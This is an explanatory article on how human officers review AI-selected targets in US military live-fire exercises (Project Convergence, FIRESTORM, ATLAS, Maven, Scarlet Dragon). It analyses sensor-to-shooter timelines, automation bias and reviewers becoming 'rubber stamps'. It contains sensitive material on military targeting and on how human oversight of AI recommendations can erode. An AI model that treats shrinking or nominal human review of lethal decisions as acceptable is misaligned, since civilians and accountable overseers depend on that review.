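# Human Review of AI-Selected Targets in Live-Fire Military Exercises

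## How a machine-selected target reaches a human for approval

A live-fire exercise is military training in which troops fire real ammunition at practice targets on a cleared range. Since 2020 the US Army, later joined by allies, has used these exercises to practice with software that finds possible targets in drone and satellite images, ranks them, proposes a weapon for each and prepares the shot. A machine-selected target is any object or person the software puts forward that no one has yet approved. An officer checks the proposal, a step called the review, and then accepts or rejects it.

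Commanders stress that people make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, opens a study of military software with his remark. Both of Cooper's claims can be true, but they don't establish how carefully a person reviews a target, which depends on where in the process the review happens and what the reviewer sees on the screen.

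### From the sensor to the gun

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' joint manual on targeting, divides an attack on a newly found target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Army's version has four: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, has matched AI methods to each of the Army's steps.

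A drone or satellite photographs the barn, and computer-vision software trained on labeled pictures of launchers marks the vehicle. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, a yellow box appears around the vehicle on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An intelligence analyst then checks the label, but if the software has failed to mark the family car on the far side of the barn, nothing prompts anyone to look at it.

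Next, analysts need an identification firm enough to act on and a location precise enough for the weapon. *JP 3-60* puts both in the fix step. The identification may rest on visual recognition, electronic signals or friend-or-foe systems. Analysts also estimate how long the launcher will stay put, because that sets the deadline for the remaining steps. Software now gathers this material onto one map. CSIS reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that AI is speeding up find and fix, and that people are losing the chance to cross-check before the commander makes the final call.

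A sensor then tracks the launcher. If the sensor loses it, the analysts usually have to locate it again, because whatever is by the barn an hour later may not be the launcher.

Most of the deliberation belongs in the step that *JP 3-60* calls "target". Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may shoot) and the list of places that nobody may strike. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, blue boxes on the Maven map mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. Staff also estimate collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property. *JP 3-60* forbids them to base the decision on a number alone, and commanders must refer the most sensitive cases to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The manual acknowledges that this step can take a long time, which makes it the obvious place to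 save time.

Software can also help the reviewer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes AI that supplies extra data, which the user confirms or rejects before it enters the collateral check. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organization CNA, proposed one alert for when people walk into the target area and another for when the scene no longer matches the damage estimate. These alerts would be more useful to a reviewer who has doubts, because they would give a reason to stop, while most of the software in the chain gives reasons to proceed.

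The next steps are setting the target's priority and weapon-target pairing, the choice of which weapon or unit should attack which target. Maven proposes and ranks the available weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Getting a target this far takes little effort. Truthdig's critical commentary *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a public demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how to move a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The top option on a ranked list is easy to accept, but there is reason for care because, according to *JP 3-60*, planners pair weapons with targets using nominal performance figures, and the unit that will shoot may have better figures.

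For artillery, software converts the target's coordinates into a firing solution, which gives the gun's direction, elevation and propellant charge. Computers have done this calculation for decades, and it is the least contentious part of the chain. Soldiers at the guns check that the numbers are safe and match the coordinates. They typically work from a grid reference and a brief description, without an image of the target, so they won't notice if it was misidentified.

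The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the engagement, and the order goes to the shooter as a fire mission. The time between approval and order is shrinking. According to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a 2026 report by Rozouvan for the defense publisher Janes, parts of the software behind Maven can connect sensor to weapon automatically once a person has approved the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target on a phone or tablet.

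After impact, the user watches the barn through the sensor feeds and makes a first estimate of the damage. Under the manual, staff generally do not recommend a second attack based on that estimate, though a commander may order one after a confirmed miss. The estimate is also a poor check on the original decision, because a burnt-out truck and a burnt-out launcher may look similar from above.

### Three acts that go by the name of approval

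An official who says that a human approved a strike could mean any of three things.

- *Confirming identity*: a person looks at the evidence and agrees that the object by the barn is a rocket launcher.
- *Judging lawfulness*: a person decides that the launcher is a military objective, and that the expected harm to anyone in the barn would not be excessive against the military gain.
- *Releasing the weapon*: a person gives the order to fire, or presses the button that sends it.

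*JP 3-60* places identification in the fix step, the determination of lawfulness in the target step, and release in the engage step. A correct identification does not settle whether anyone should attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants and still miss facts that count against attacking them. It refers to the old problem of the naked soldier, in which the law allows a rifleman to shoot an enemy caught bathing, but many riflemen would spare him.

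A person can release a weapon without knowing whether the target has been correctly identified or whether attacking it is lawful. By the time a request reaches the approving officer, those two judgments may appear only as entries on a form. The officer may be unable to tell whether someone filled them in carefully or hurriedly, or accepted what the software had entered.

Artillery crews fire at ground they cannot see, trusting that an observer has looked at it for them. This works as long as someone did look. Targeting now runs across several sites and networked systems, which *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* calls distributed agency, and each person in the chain can reasonably suppose that someone else has checked the target. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes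 the result, in which someone launches an attack based on the software's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful, and so acts as a "human rubber stamp". A commander could then truthfully report that a human approved every strike in a campaign, even if no human had identified any of the targets.

In his Modern War Institute article, Crifasi proposes that Army doctrine name the points at which a human must make a decision, which would at least make it possible to ask who made each one.

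### In the loop and on the loop

The Pentagon describes Maven as a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the consequences of a false identification in the two kinds of system. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the error can lead directly to an attack, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

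The safety of a decision-support system depends heavily on the person using it, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn that person into a "passive approver". Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that such systems formally preserve human authority, but that time pressure, limited attention and opaque software leave the human with only a marginal role. Decision-support software also influences targeting earlier than an autonomous weapon does, because it is used to draw up target lists before any mission starts.

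Whether Maven is a weapons system is disputed. Palantir, which built it, holds that sending target coordinates to a fighter jet does not amount to releasing a munition. Hvylya's *Absolutely a weapons system* reports that General Christopher Donahue of the US Army, asked in an interview for WIRED whether Maven was a weapons system, answered "Oh, absolutely".

A system with a human in the loop does not act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Officers use the terms loosely. Colonel John Ohlund of the US Air Force, in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, uses "on the loop" when the computer does all the recommending and sequencing and the human "will then just make some final decisions". Crifasi uses it for commanders who remain the final arbiters of lethal force. On the stricter definitions above, both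 men are describing a human in the loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon will not fire without their approval, however little thought they give it.

### What a reviewer needs in order to deliberate

A reviewer can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the output even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares both tendencies at the US Military Academy at West Point and in the general public. To avoid both, a reviewer must tell good recommendations from bad ones, which requires time, evidence independent of the recommendation, an understanding of how the system fails, and authority to refuse without penalty. An exercise or a campaign can provide one of these without the others.

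The time a reviewer needs depends on the check. Reading a label takes a second or two, while opening another video feed and searching for people near the target takes much longer. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, argues that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exclusions for time-critical defenses. Five seconds may be enough to halt something obviously wrong, but it seems too short to weigh civilian harm.

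Evidence is independent only if it could have come out differently had the recommendation been wrong. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that the boxed vehicle is a launcher, and then a radio signal is intercepted of a type that turns up nine times in ten when a launcher is present and one time in ten when none is. The signal raises the odds to 81 to 1. A second screen that repeats the software's label leaves them at 9 to 1, because it would show the same label even if the software were wrong. The picture inside the yellow box adds more than the second screen but less than the radio signal, because the analyst interprets the picture differently from the algorithm but both rely on the same pixels.

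Users who understand how the system fails know when to be suspicious of it. ARI warns that targeting software can give wrong answers with high confidence in an unfamiliar theater, and gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. Users can learn some of this for themselves. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that soldiers noticed the algorithm's performance dropping as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

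Others hope the software will explain its recommendations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has promised machine-learning systems that can describe their rationale, strengths and weaknesses. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* treats that promise as part of an idealized picture that militaries are too ready to adopt. An explanation of one recommendation is probably less useful to a reviewer than a record of how often the software has been wrong on similar ground.

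The human reviewer must have real authority to refuse a target. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Authority to refuse is a form of causal power, while independent evidence and familiarity with the system's failures are part of the knowledge required. They also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to change anything, such as a stop button that does not work. An officer who may refuse in theory, but must justify each refusal to an impatient superior, has something close to a pseudo-option.

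*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the overseer's willingness to accept risk and the reputational damage of causing a delay among the factors that shape an intervention. Having no real choice may also affect how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one.

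An army could publish data on all four conditions: how many seconds reviewers spent on each decision, which other sources they opened, what error rates they knew about, and how many recommendations they refused. Refusals would be the easiest to count. If a unit approves all 200 recommendations it receives, either the software made no mistakes or the reviewers caught none of them.

### What a firing range can test

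The 18th Airborne Corps built up Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercise series. According to Probasco, troops practice the whole sequence of finding possible targets, filtering out the unlawful ones, and assigning the rest to firing units. They begin with basic simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

Live fire adds conditions that a simulator cannot. Messages have to cross real data links between real units, and if a connection breaks, a gun doesn't receive its order. Timing runs from detection to impact. Staff have close to their real workload, and they know that a wrong coordinate could kill a colleague.

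A live-fire range usually contains nothing that a careful reviewer should refuse to approve as a target. Staff have cleared the area, so no civilians are present. Staff also set out the targets, usually of familiar kinds, and no enemy is disguising decoys as launchers. Planners can add civilians and decoys to the simulated part of an exercise, but they will not expose real civilians to live fire.

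If every object in the impact area is a legitimate target, an officer who approves everything without looking makes no errors, so a perfect score is not evidence of review. Measuring the review requires planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the officer approves. The number planted has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be missing about a quarter of them in the long run. Planting errors is dangerous when the guns are loaded, so a simulator is the best place to test the reviewer, while a live-fire event is better for testing the communications links and the timing.

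Before a gun fires in training, range safety staff also check that its direction, elevation and charge will put the round inside the impact area, and anyone who sees a danger can call a halt. The safety staff have time, make their own calculation, and can refuse without being blamed for it. They need to know where the round will land, but not whether the software identified the target correctly. In war, an army keeps some of these checks, chiefly to protect its own troops, but the range staff do not deploy with it. An exercise that ends without an accident is therefore partly a test of the range staff.

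## Project Convergence 2020: software that pairs targets with weapons

In August 2020 the US Army brought several hundred soldiers, engineers and contractors to Yuma Proving Ground, a weapons range in the Arizona desert, to test whether its experimental drones, guns and software could work together. The event, called Project Convergence, was the first in a series that reached Capstone 6 in 2026. Software called FIRESTORM, short for FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations, recommended which weapon should fire at which target, and real weapons then fired. After five weeks of work, the Army showed the results to its senior leaders and to reporters on September 21 and 23.

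### What the Army fired, and who approved it

The scenario was a land invasion in 2035, with mock-ups of air-defense launchers, rocket launchers and tanks standing in for the enemy. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the opening engagement. Satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where an AI system called Prometheus combined them and marked targets. The target data then went to a shared digital map. FIRESTORM, which ran inside the map program, recommended a prototype long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance and the number of other threats. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 km away.

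*Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (Government Executive, 2020) gives a firsthand account of the same type of cannon hitting a rocket launcher at 56 km and a Gray Eagle drone hitting an armored vehicle with a Hellfire missile. A second drone tried to drop a glide bomb, but the communications link failed briefly and it's unclear whether the bomb left the aircraft. In several cases the video showed the target still standing after the shot.

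General Mike Murray, whose Army Futures Command ran the project, said the misses didn't really matter. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the demonstrations, explained why in Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020* (2020): the Army had come to speed up the flow of information from sensor to weapon, not to practice precision fire. By that standard, passing a wrongly identified target quickly from sensor to weapon would also have counted as a success. But Coffman admitted to Government Executive that the target-recognition software was "brittle" and needed more training data.

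It is less clear when a person became involved. Before the demonstrations, Coffman said in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020) that a human had to confirm each detection as an enemy or a threat before any fire mission. FIRESTORM could also swing a truck's roof gun onto a target, but the gunner had to look through the sights and pull the trigger. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* (2020) describes less human review in one demonstration. FIRESTORM classified an object in satellite data as an air-defense weapon, gave it priority and recommended a howitzer, and a human "finally became involved" when a commander decided to strike.

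If that account is complete, the commander confirmed the target's identity and ordered the shot in a single decision, using material the software had prepared. A second check would have been useful, because an Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. Operators sent a drone to check what Prometheus had found, but only in some engagements. Government Executive, C4ISRNET and Stars and Stripes all had reporters at Yuma, and none reported an operator rejecting a recommendation.

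### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

The best-known result of Project Convergence 2020 is that the time from sensor to shooter fell from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In a webcast before the September demonstrations, Murray said the Army was having "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in less than 20 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. The U.S. Army (2020) later reported 32 seconds in its own account of the exercise, and *Project Convergence*, an article by Murray and Hagner in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, gave a figure of less than 30. These accounts measure the time between different start and end points.

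| Account | Before | At Yuma | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense, quoting Murray | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds | Satellite detection to shots fired |
| C4ISRNET, citing Army officials | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Collection of sensor data to the order to engage |
| U.S. Army | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying information back to the soldier |
| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | A call-for-fire mission |
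| Stars and Stripes | Tens of minutes | Under one minute | Satellite sighting to the cannon firing |
| Government Executive | 15 minutes | Under one minute | Sensing the target to hitting it |

The last row can't be right for the long cannon shots, because a howitzer shell takes more than a minute to travel 40 km. C4ISRNET reports that in the opening engagement the shell's flight took longer than all the steps from identifying the target to sending the order.

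Twenty seconds was also a best case. The officials who spoke to C4ISRNET said the time depended on network quality and the number of hops the data made, and the developers who spoke to Fox News (2020) said "as little as" 20 seconds "in some cases". In *Lessons learned* (Roque 2020), Ashley Roque of Janes, who was also at Yuma, treated 20 seconds as a goal that the Army had "seemingly achieved" amid multiple misfires.

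The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020) probably repeats Murray's claim rather than independently confirming it. It says the Army "supposedly" completed the sequence within 20 seconds, and its description of the route, from satellites and drones through Washington state to a howitzer, a Gray Eagle or another ground platform, closely matches Murray's webcast. The updated paper still used the word "supposedly" (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

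None of these accounts explains how the 20-minute baseline was measured, or gives the number of timed runs and their spread. They support a drop from between 10 and 20 minutes to about half a minute in favorable runs of a rehearsed demonstration, and they rely on the Army's own account for those figures. The Army had built the network for the occasion, and Coffman conceded in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan 2020) that it would not be "sufficient to scale".

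The reported times that end with an order or a shot include human review, because a person had to approve before either could happen. The Army's 32-second figure, which covers the relaying of data, may not include it. The length of the review does not appear in any account. In the 20-second version, it must have been well under 20 seconds, because that total also included the satellite link, the image processing and the transmission to Yuma.

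Much of the time saved may have come from work other than deliberation. FIRESTORM made sure that two units did not fire at the same target, a check that officers otherwise made by telephone, and removing those calls does not worsen anyone's judgment. But even if staff had spent 19 of the old 20 minutes on calls and retyping, and only one minute thinking about the target, that minute would not fit in the new, shorter process.

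The reviewer arguably doesn't have to judge each target from scratch, because a commander can decide beforehand that any enemy air-defense launcher in a given area is worth firing on. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the object is one. This makes the review depend entirely on identification, the part Coffman called brittle. Allowing a little more time for identification would have delayed the strike only slightly. If a shell is in the air for 90 seconds, doubling a 20-second process adds less than a fifth to the time between detection and impact.

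Lieutenant General Charles Flynn, then an Army deputy chief of staff, complained to reporters at Yuma about waiting three hours to get a target approved through "some laborious process". Murray and Hagner affirmed that a person would always make the decision, but they wrote of the debate over whether humans should be in or on the loop that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

### Why a good pairing can look wrong

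Weapon-target pairing is given to software both for speed and because the problem is hard for people. Mathematicians call it an assignment problem. Each weapon suits each target to a different degree, and the task is to find the matching with the highest total suitability. Three weapons and three targets can be matched one-to-one in six ways. Ten of each can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, which is too many for a staff officer to compare but easy for a computer to handle.

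Suppose an officer has a cannon, an armed drone and a mortar, each with one shot, and the software has found a rocket launcher, a radar and a supply truck. These invented figures give the chance that each weapon destroys each target.

| Target | Cannon | Drone | Mortar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Radar | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Truck | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If all three targets matter equally, the best plan is the one that destroys the most targets on average. That average is the sum of each target's chance of being destroyed.

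| Launcher | Radar | Truck | Targets destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Cannon | Mortar | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 |
| Cannon | Drone | Mortar | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7 |
| Cannon | Mortar | Drone | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| Mortar | Cannon | Drone | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| Drone | Mortar | Cannon | 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Mortar | Drone | Cannon | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

The first plan is clearly better, but two of its three recommendations look like mistakes when an officer reviews them one pairing at a time. The software recommends the drone for the launcher, although the cannon would be more likely to destroy it, and the mortar for the truck, although the mortar is the worst of the three choices. If the officer "corrects" the first pairing by assigning the cannon to the launcher, the launcher's chance of destruction rises by 10 points. But the cannon is the only weapon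 that works well against the radar, so the average falls to 1.7.

The officer could still be right, because the calculation counted a launcher and a truck as equals, and software with the wrong values can produce the wrong plan even if its arithmetic is correct. If destroying the launcher is worth more than five times as much as destroying either of the other targets, perhaps because it is about to fire on a crowded base, then the cannon should go to the launcher.

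Refusing a target can also change which pairings are best for the others. Suppose the officer doubts that the radar was identified correctly and rejects it. The two remaining recommendations, drone on launcher and mortar on truck, now average 1.3, but moving the cannon to the launcher and the drone to the truck would average 1.5. An officer who approves or rejects each line separately won't see this better option unless the software runs again after each refusal.

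So to judge a pairing, the officer needs to see the whole table, the value the software gave each target, the next-best plan and how far behind it is. Knowing where the percentages came from would also help. In this example, the drone's chance against the launcher could drop from 80 percent to 40 before another plan caught up, so an officer who suspects that 80 is optimistic need not worry about it. Much of this information exists in a form that software could display. The U.S. Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* describes a later program that matches drones to targets by range, target priority, probability of kill and ammunition use, with a platoon leader entering the commander's guidance. However, even the full table contains no evidence about whether the radar was identified correctly.

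The published accounts don't give FIRESTORM's algorithm, and it may not have solved the problem this way. Coffman told Stars and Stripes that the technology let the Army's "most effective killers" go after the highest-priority target. Taken literally, that rule assigns the launcher to the cannon and yields 1.7. The demonstrations also didn't test the software very hard. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020), the plan was to use two sensors, two shooters and two targets at a time, and there are only two ways to match two weapons one-to-one with two targets.

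Ketula Patel, who managed FIRESTORM, acknowledged in AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) that the 2020 version had a single "decision node" and that soldiers would not use the system until 2021. The Army had already publicized how fast FIRESTORM made recommendations, but when asked about the benefit of choosing the best shooter over any available one, Patel said "we don't have quantified data" and pointed to simulations planned for the 2022 fiscal year.

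### ATLAS and the gunner's last look

ATLAS, a separate Army project, applied similar ideas inside a single armored vehicle and had run into trouble before FIRESTORM reached Yuma. In early 2019, the Army asked companies and academics for ideas for an "Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System" that would "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process". Quartz reported the request under a headline about tanks becoming AI-powered killing machines.

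Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, became the most prominent critic. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), he called the project "lethal autonomy in all but name" because the Army could easily remove the human approval step. He also warned of automation bias and said gunners should look for targets themselves rather than wait for the machine to suggest them.

The Army responded by adding a paragraph to the notice. Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) reports that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested the change. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* reproduces the new text, which said that the program remained subject to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and that nothing in the notice changed that policy. By late 2020, "Automated" in the program's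 name had become "Aided".

Neither edit changed the machine, but the engineers had a better answer to Russell's first objection. They told Breaking Defense that the gun could not fire unless a soldier held down a palm switch, which ATLAS could not press. The crew could also add or delete items on the software's list of "objects of interest", or turn the software off. Automation bias is harder to prevent through engineering. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, thought the display could influence a gunner's decision, with bright red crosshairs encouraging a shot and yellow labels encouraging caution.

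Reporters saw the ATLAS prototype at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in October 2020. An infrared camera scanned the range, and the software displayed pictures of possible targets on the left of a touchscreen. When the gunner tapped one, the turret swung a 50mm cannon onto it and the system recommended ammunition. The gunner could then fire, change the settings or disengage. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the pictures on the screen showed dummy soldiers and vehicles and one real pickup truck. In most wars, a gunner would have to think before firing on a pickup truck. ATLAS allows for this by having the gunner look at the target through the gun's own sights before firing, which gives a closer view than the touchscreen picture. An officer approving an artillery mission, by contrast, may see only what the software has put on the map.

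According to a video at Aberdeen, a crew could engage three targets in the time it then took to engage one, which would leave a third of the time for each, including the crew's look at it. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that officials declined to say how much faster the system was. About 40 soldiers had tried it by then, mostly in virtual reality and none with live ammunition.

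MilitarySpot's *Army Soldiers Test New Sensor Capabilities* (2021), which carries an Army release, reports that soldiers in the laboratory easily lost track of where they had been scanning when they tapped a picture and the view jumped to the possible target. This matters because a gunner's own search is the main chance of finding what the software missed, and the software's suggestions were interrupting that search. The engineers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position.

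In November 2022 the Army tested ATLAS on an Abrams tank in California, in a mock battle that used lasers to score hits. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* (2023) relied only on the Army's photographs and captions. These repeated the claim of engaging three targets in the time of one, but did not include how many false targets there were or how many the gunners rejected.

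## Scarlet Dragon and Maven: the goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour

In 2020, the year of the first Project Convergence, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing a different targeting system, the Maven Smart System, in North Carolina. The corps is a field headquarters that commands several divisions, including the 82nd and 101st Airborne, and sends troops abroad at short notice. Its exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, turned Maven into software that artillery staff could use. The exercises also led Army leaders to hope that firing units could one day make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

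### From a basement to a rocket launcher

The series started as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the Corps headquarters at Fort Bragg, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Later that year, the Corps fired at a real target. According to a Bloomberg article excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an AI program scanned satellite images one summer evening, identified a decommissioned tank and presented it to soldiers in the command post for confirmation. After they confirmed the target, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. OODA Loop describes this as the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

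Brigadier General John Cogbill, the Corps' deputy commander, gave a different version in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. He placed the first exercise in late 2020, with an inflatable tank as the target and a Marine missile system as the shooter. The two accounts may describe separate shots, or one shot with the details confused. Either way, the review was easy, because a tank on the Corps' own training ground is hard to mistake for anything else. Cogbill said that passing the target to the launcher took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, and that by August 2024 the Corps could do it in under one minute.

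Other services and commands connected their own sensors and software to Maven in the October 2021 edition, and NATO members joined an exercise in 2023, Probasco reports. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* shows a HIMARS firing a rocket in Utah on February 2, 2023. The Corps now holds the exercise three times a year. In December 2025 its artillery brigade practiced driving a HIMARS off a transport aircraft, receiving target data through Maven, carrying out a quick fire mission and getting back on board. The same edition tested a single data layer linking sensors, shooters and decision-makers, according to the Sandhills Sentinel's *XVIII Airborne Corps concludes exercise Scarlet Dragon*. The Corps planned a September 2026 edition with a large counter-drone component, and more than 50 companies came to Fort Bragg in August to prepare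 for it, Hocson (2026) reports in *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*.

### Software that changes every 90 days

Probasco's study, which Georgetown's CSET published in August 2024, explains how the Corps developed Maven so quickly. Developers delivered a new version, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the soldiers' complaints shaped the next version, all within 90 days. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the Corps' work on AI for artillery, could set goals for each cycle rather than write fixed requirements years ahead. At least 21 companies took part, and the program sometimes gave several of them the same task to see which approach worked best. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them.

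Early on, one soldier said of the software, "This s--- don't work". Probasco reports that opinions improved with experience, but that operators would still switch an algorithm off when they noticed its accuracy falling. This is better evidence of human judgment than anything reporters saw at Yuma, because it means that users were comparing the output with something else and had the authority to stop using it. But they were checking the algorithm as a whole, and a soldier who would turn it off when it failed in bad weather could still accept a single wrong label when it was generally accurate.

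Frequent updates also make it harder for reviewers to anticipate the software's mistakes, because they learn from experience with one version and the next may make different mistakes. When the US used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, the platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months, or about one every six days, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast episode with Katrina Manson. A reviewer who has learned to distrust the labels on snow-covered vehicles can't tell whether to keep doing so after an update unless someone tests the new version and passes on the results. The program hired a company to test the software continuously, but Probasco doesn't report whether its findings reached the people approving targets.

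General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps when the series began, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting rather than by development milestones, which left developers free to change direction. But if efficiency means targets handled per person or per minute, shortening the review raises it whether or not the decisions improve.

### What each person sees

In 2023 the Corps showed Manson a mock-up of Maven that used unclassified satellite images to represent a real operation. She told Bloomberg that it looked much like a map on a phone. Yellow boxes marked "points of interest", and a user could search for all ships, then narrow the search to warships. The software also draws on radar, infrared and other wavelengths people can't see, so some detections may rest on evidence that an ordinary photograph wouldn't show.

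Maven then passes each target from the analysts to the decision-makers and on to a firing unit. Probasco writes that without the software, staff do all this by hand and can make errors when they collect the data, seek permission and match munitions.

The display also changes with the user's role and security clearance, which lets the US share the system with allies, so the officer approving a target may not see what the analyst saw. An American general probably has clearance for everything, but an allied officer might have to fire on a target without being allowed to see the intelligence behind it.

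In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that Maven's developers had identified six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. With Maven, computers replace the human at three of these points, and at a fourth the human becomes a supervisor. People still make the final decision to strike, she said. These figures come from reporting in 2023 and 2024. Manson didn't list the six points, so it is hard to know how much human checking Maven removed.

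### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. The Corps was also a partner in the project, sharing data from Maven and giving the team access to training events under an agreement with CSET and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Probasco aimed to explain how the Corps built the system, and she left out details of its use because the system is still operational. Her study is therefore good evidence about contracts and engineering but weaker evidence about the quality of targeting decisions, which it didn't measure.

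Its best-known finding is that the Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff, and Probasco says it is widely viewed as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history.

The saving is impressive, but the comparison has gaps. Probasco doesn't say how many targets either cell handled, how long each took or how many mistakes they made. The 20 are people in the cell, while the 2,000 may include supporting staff outside it. The earlier cell was also fighting a war, whereas the Corps achieved its result in exercises. It isn't clear what the other 1,980 people did. The Corps lost little by doing without them if most were copying data between systems, but it lost part of its review if some were checking targets a second time.

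Probasco writes that Army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour. These decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. No Army official in her study or in Army Times claims to have reached that rate.

Journalists soon overstated the goal. Army Times wrote in its headline that small teams may be able to "probe" 1,000 targets an hour. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) used "hit" instead, and its summary described a team of 20 or fewer identifying and striking that many. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* later listed nominating up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes among the things Maven can already do, although the original figure was a hope and included decisions to dismiss targets.

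### The time budget

Twenty people working for an hour have 72,000 person-seconds in total, or 72 for each of 1,000 decisions. If three of them check each target in sequence, say an analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer, each gets 24 seconds per target. If a single commander approves every target, the commander gets 3.6 seconds for each, less than the five-second minimum that ARI proposed for decisions about autonomous weapons.

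Nobody has reported a cell of 20 working at this rate. The calculation combines a staff size that the Corps has demonstrated with a speed that Army leaders hope for. They hope for that speed from firing units in the plural, which may have many more than 20 people between them. With 2,000 staff, the same rate would allow two person-hours for each decision.

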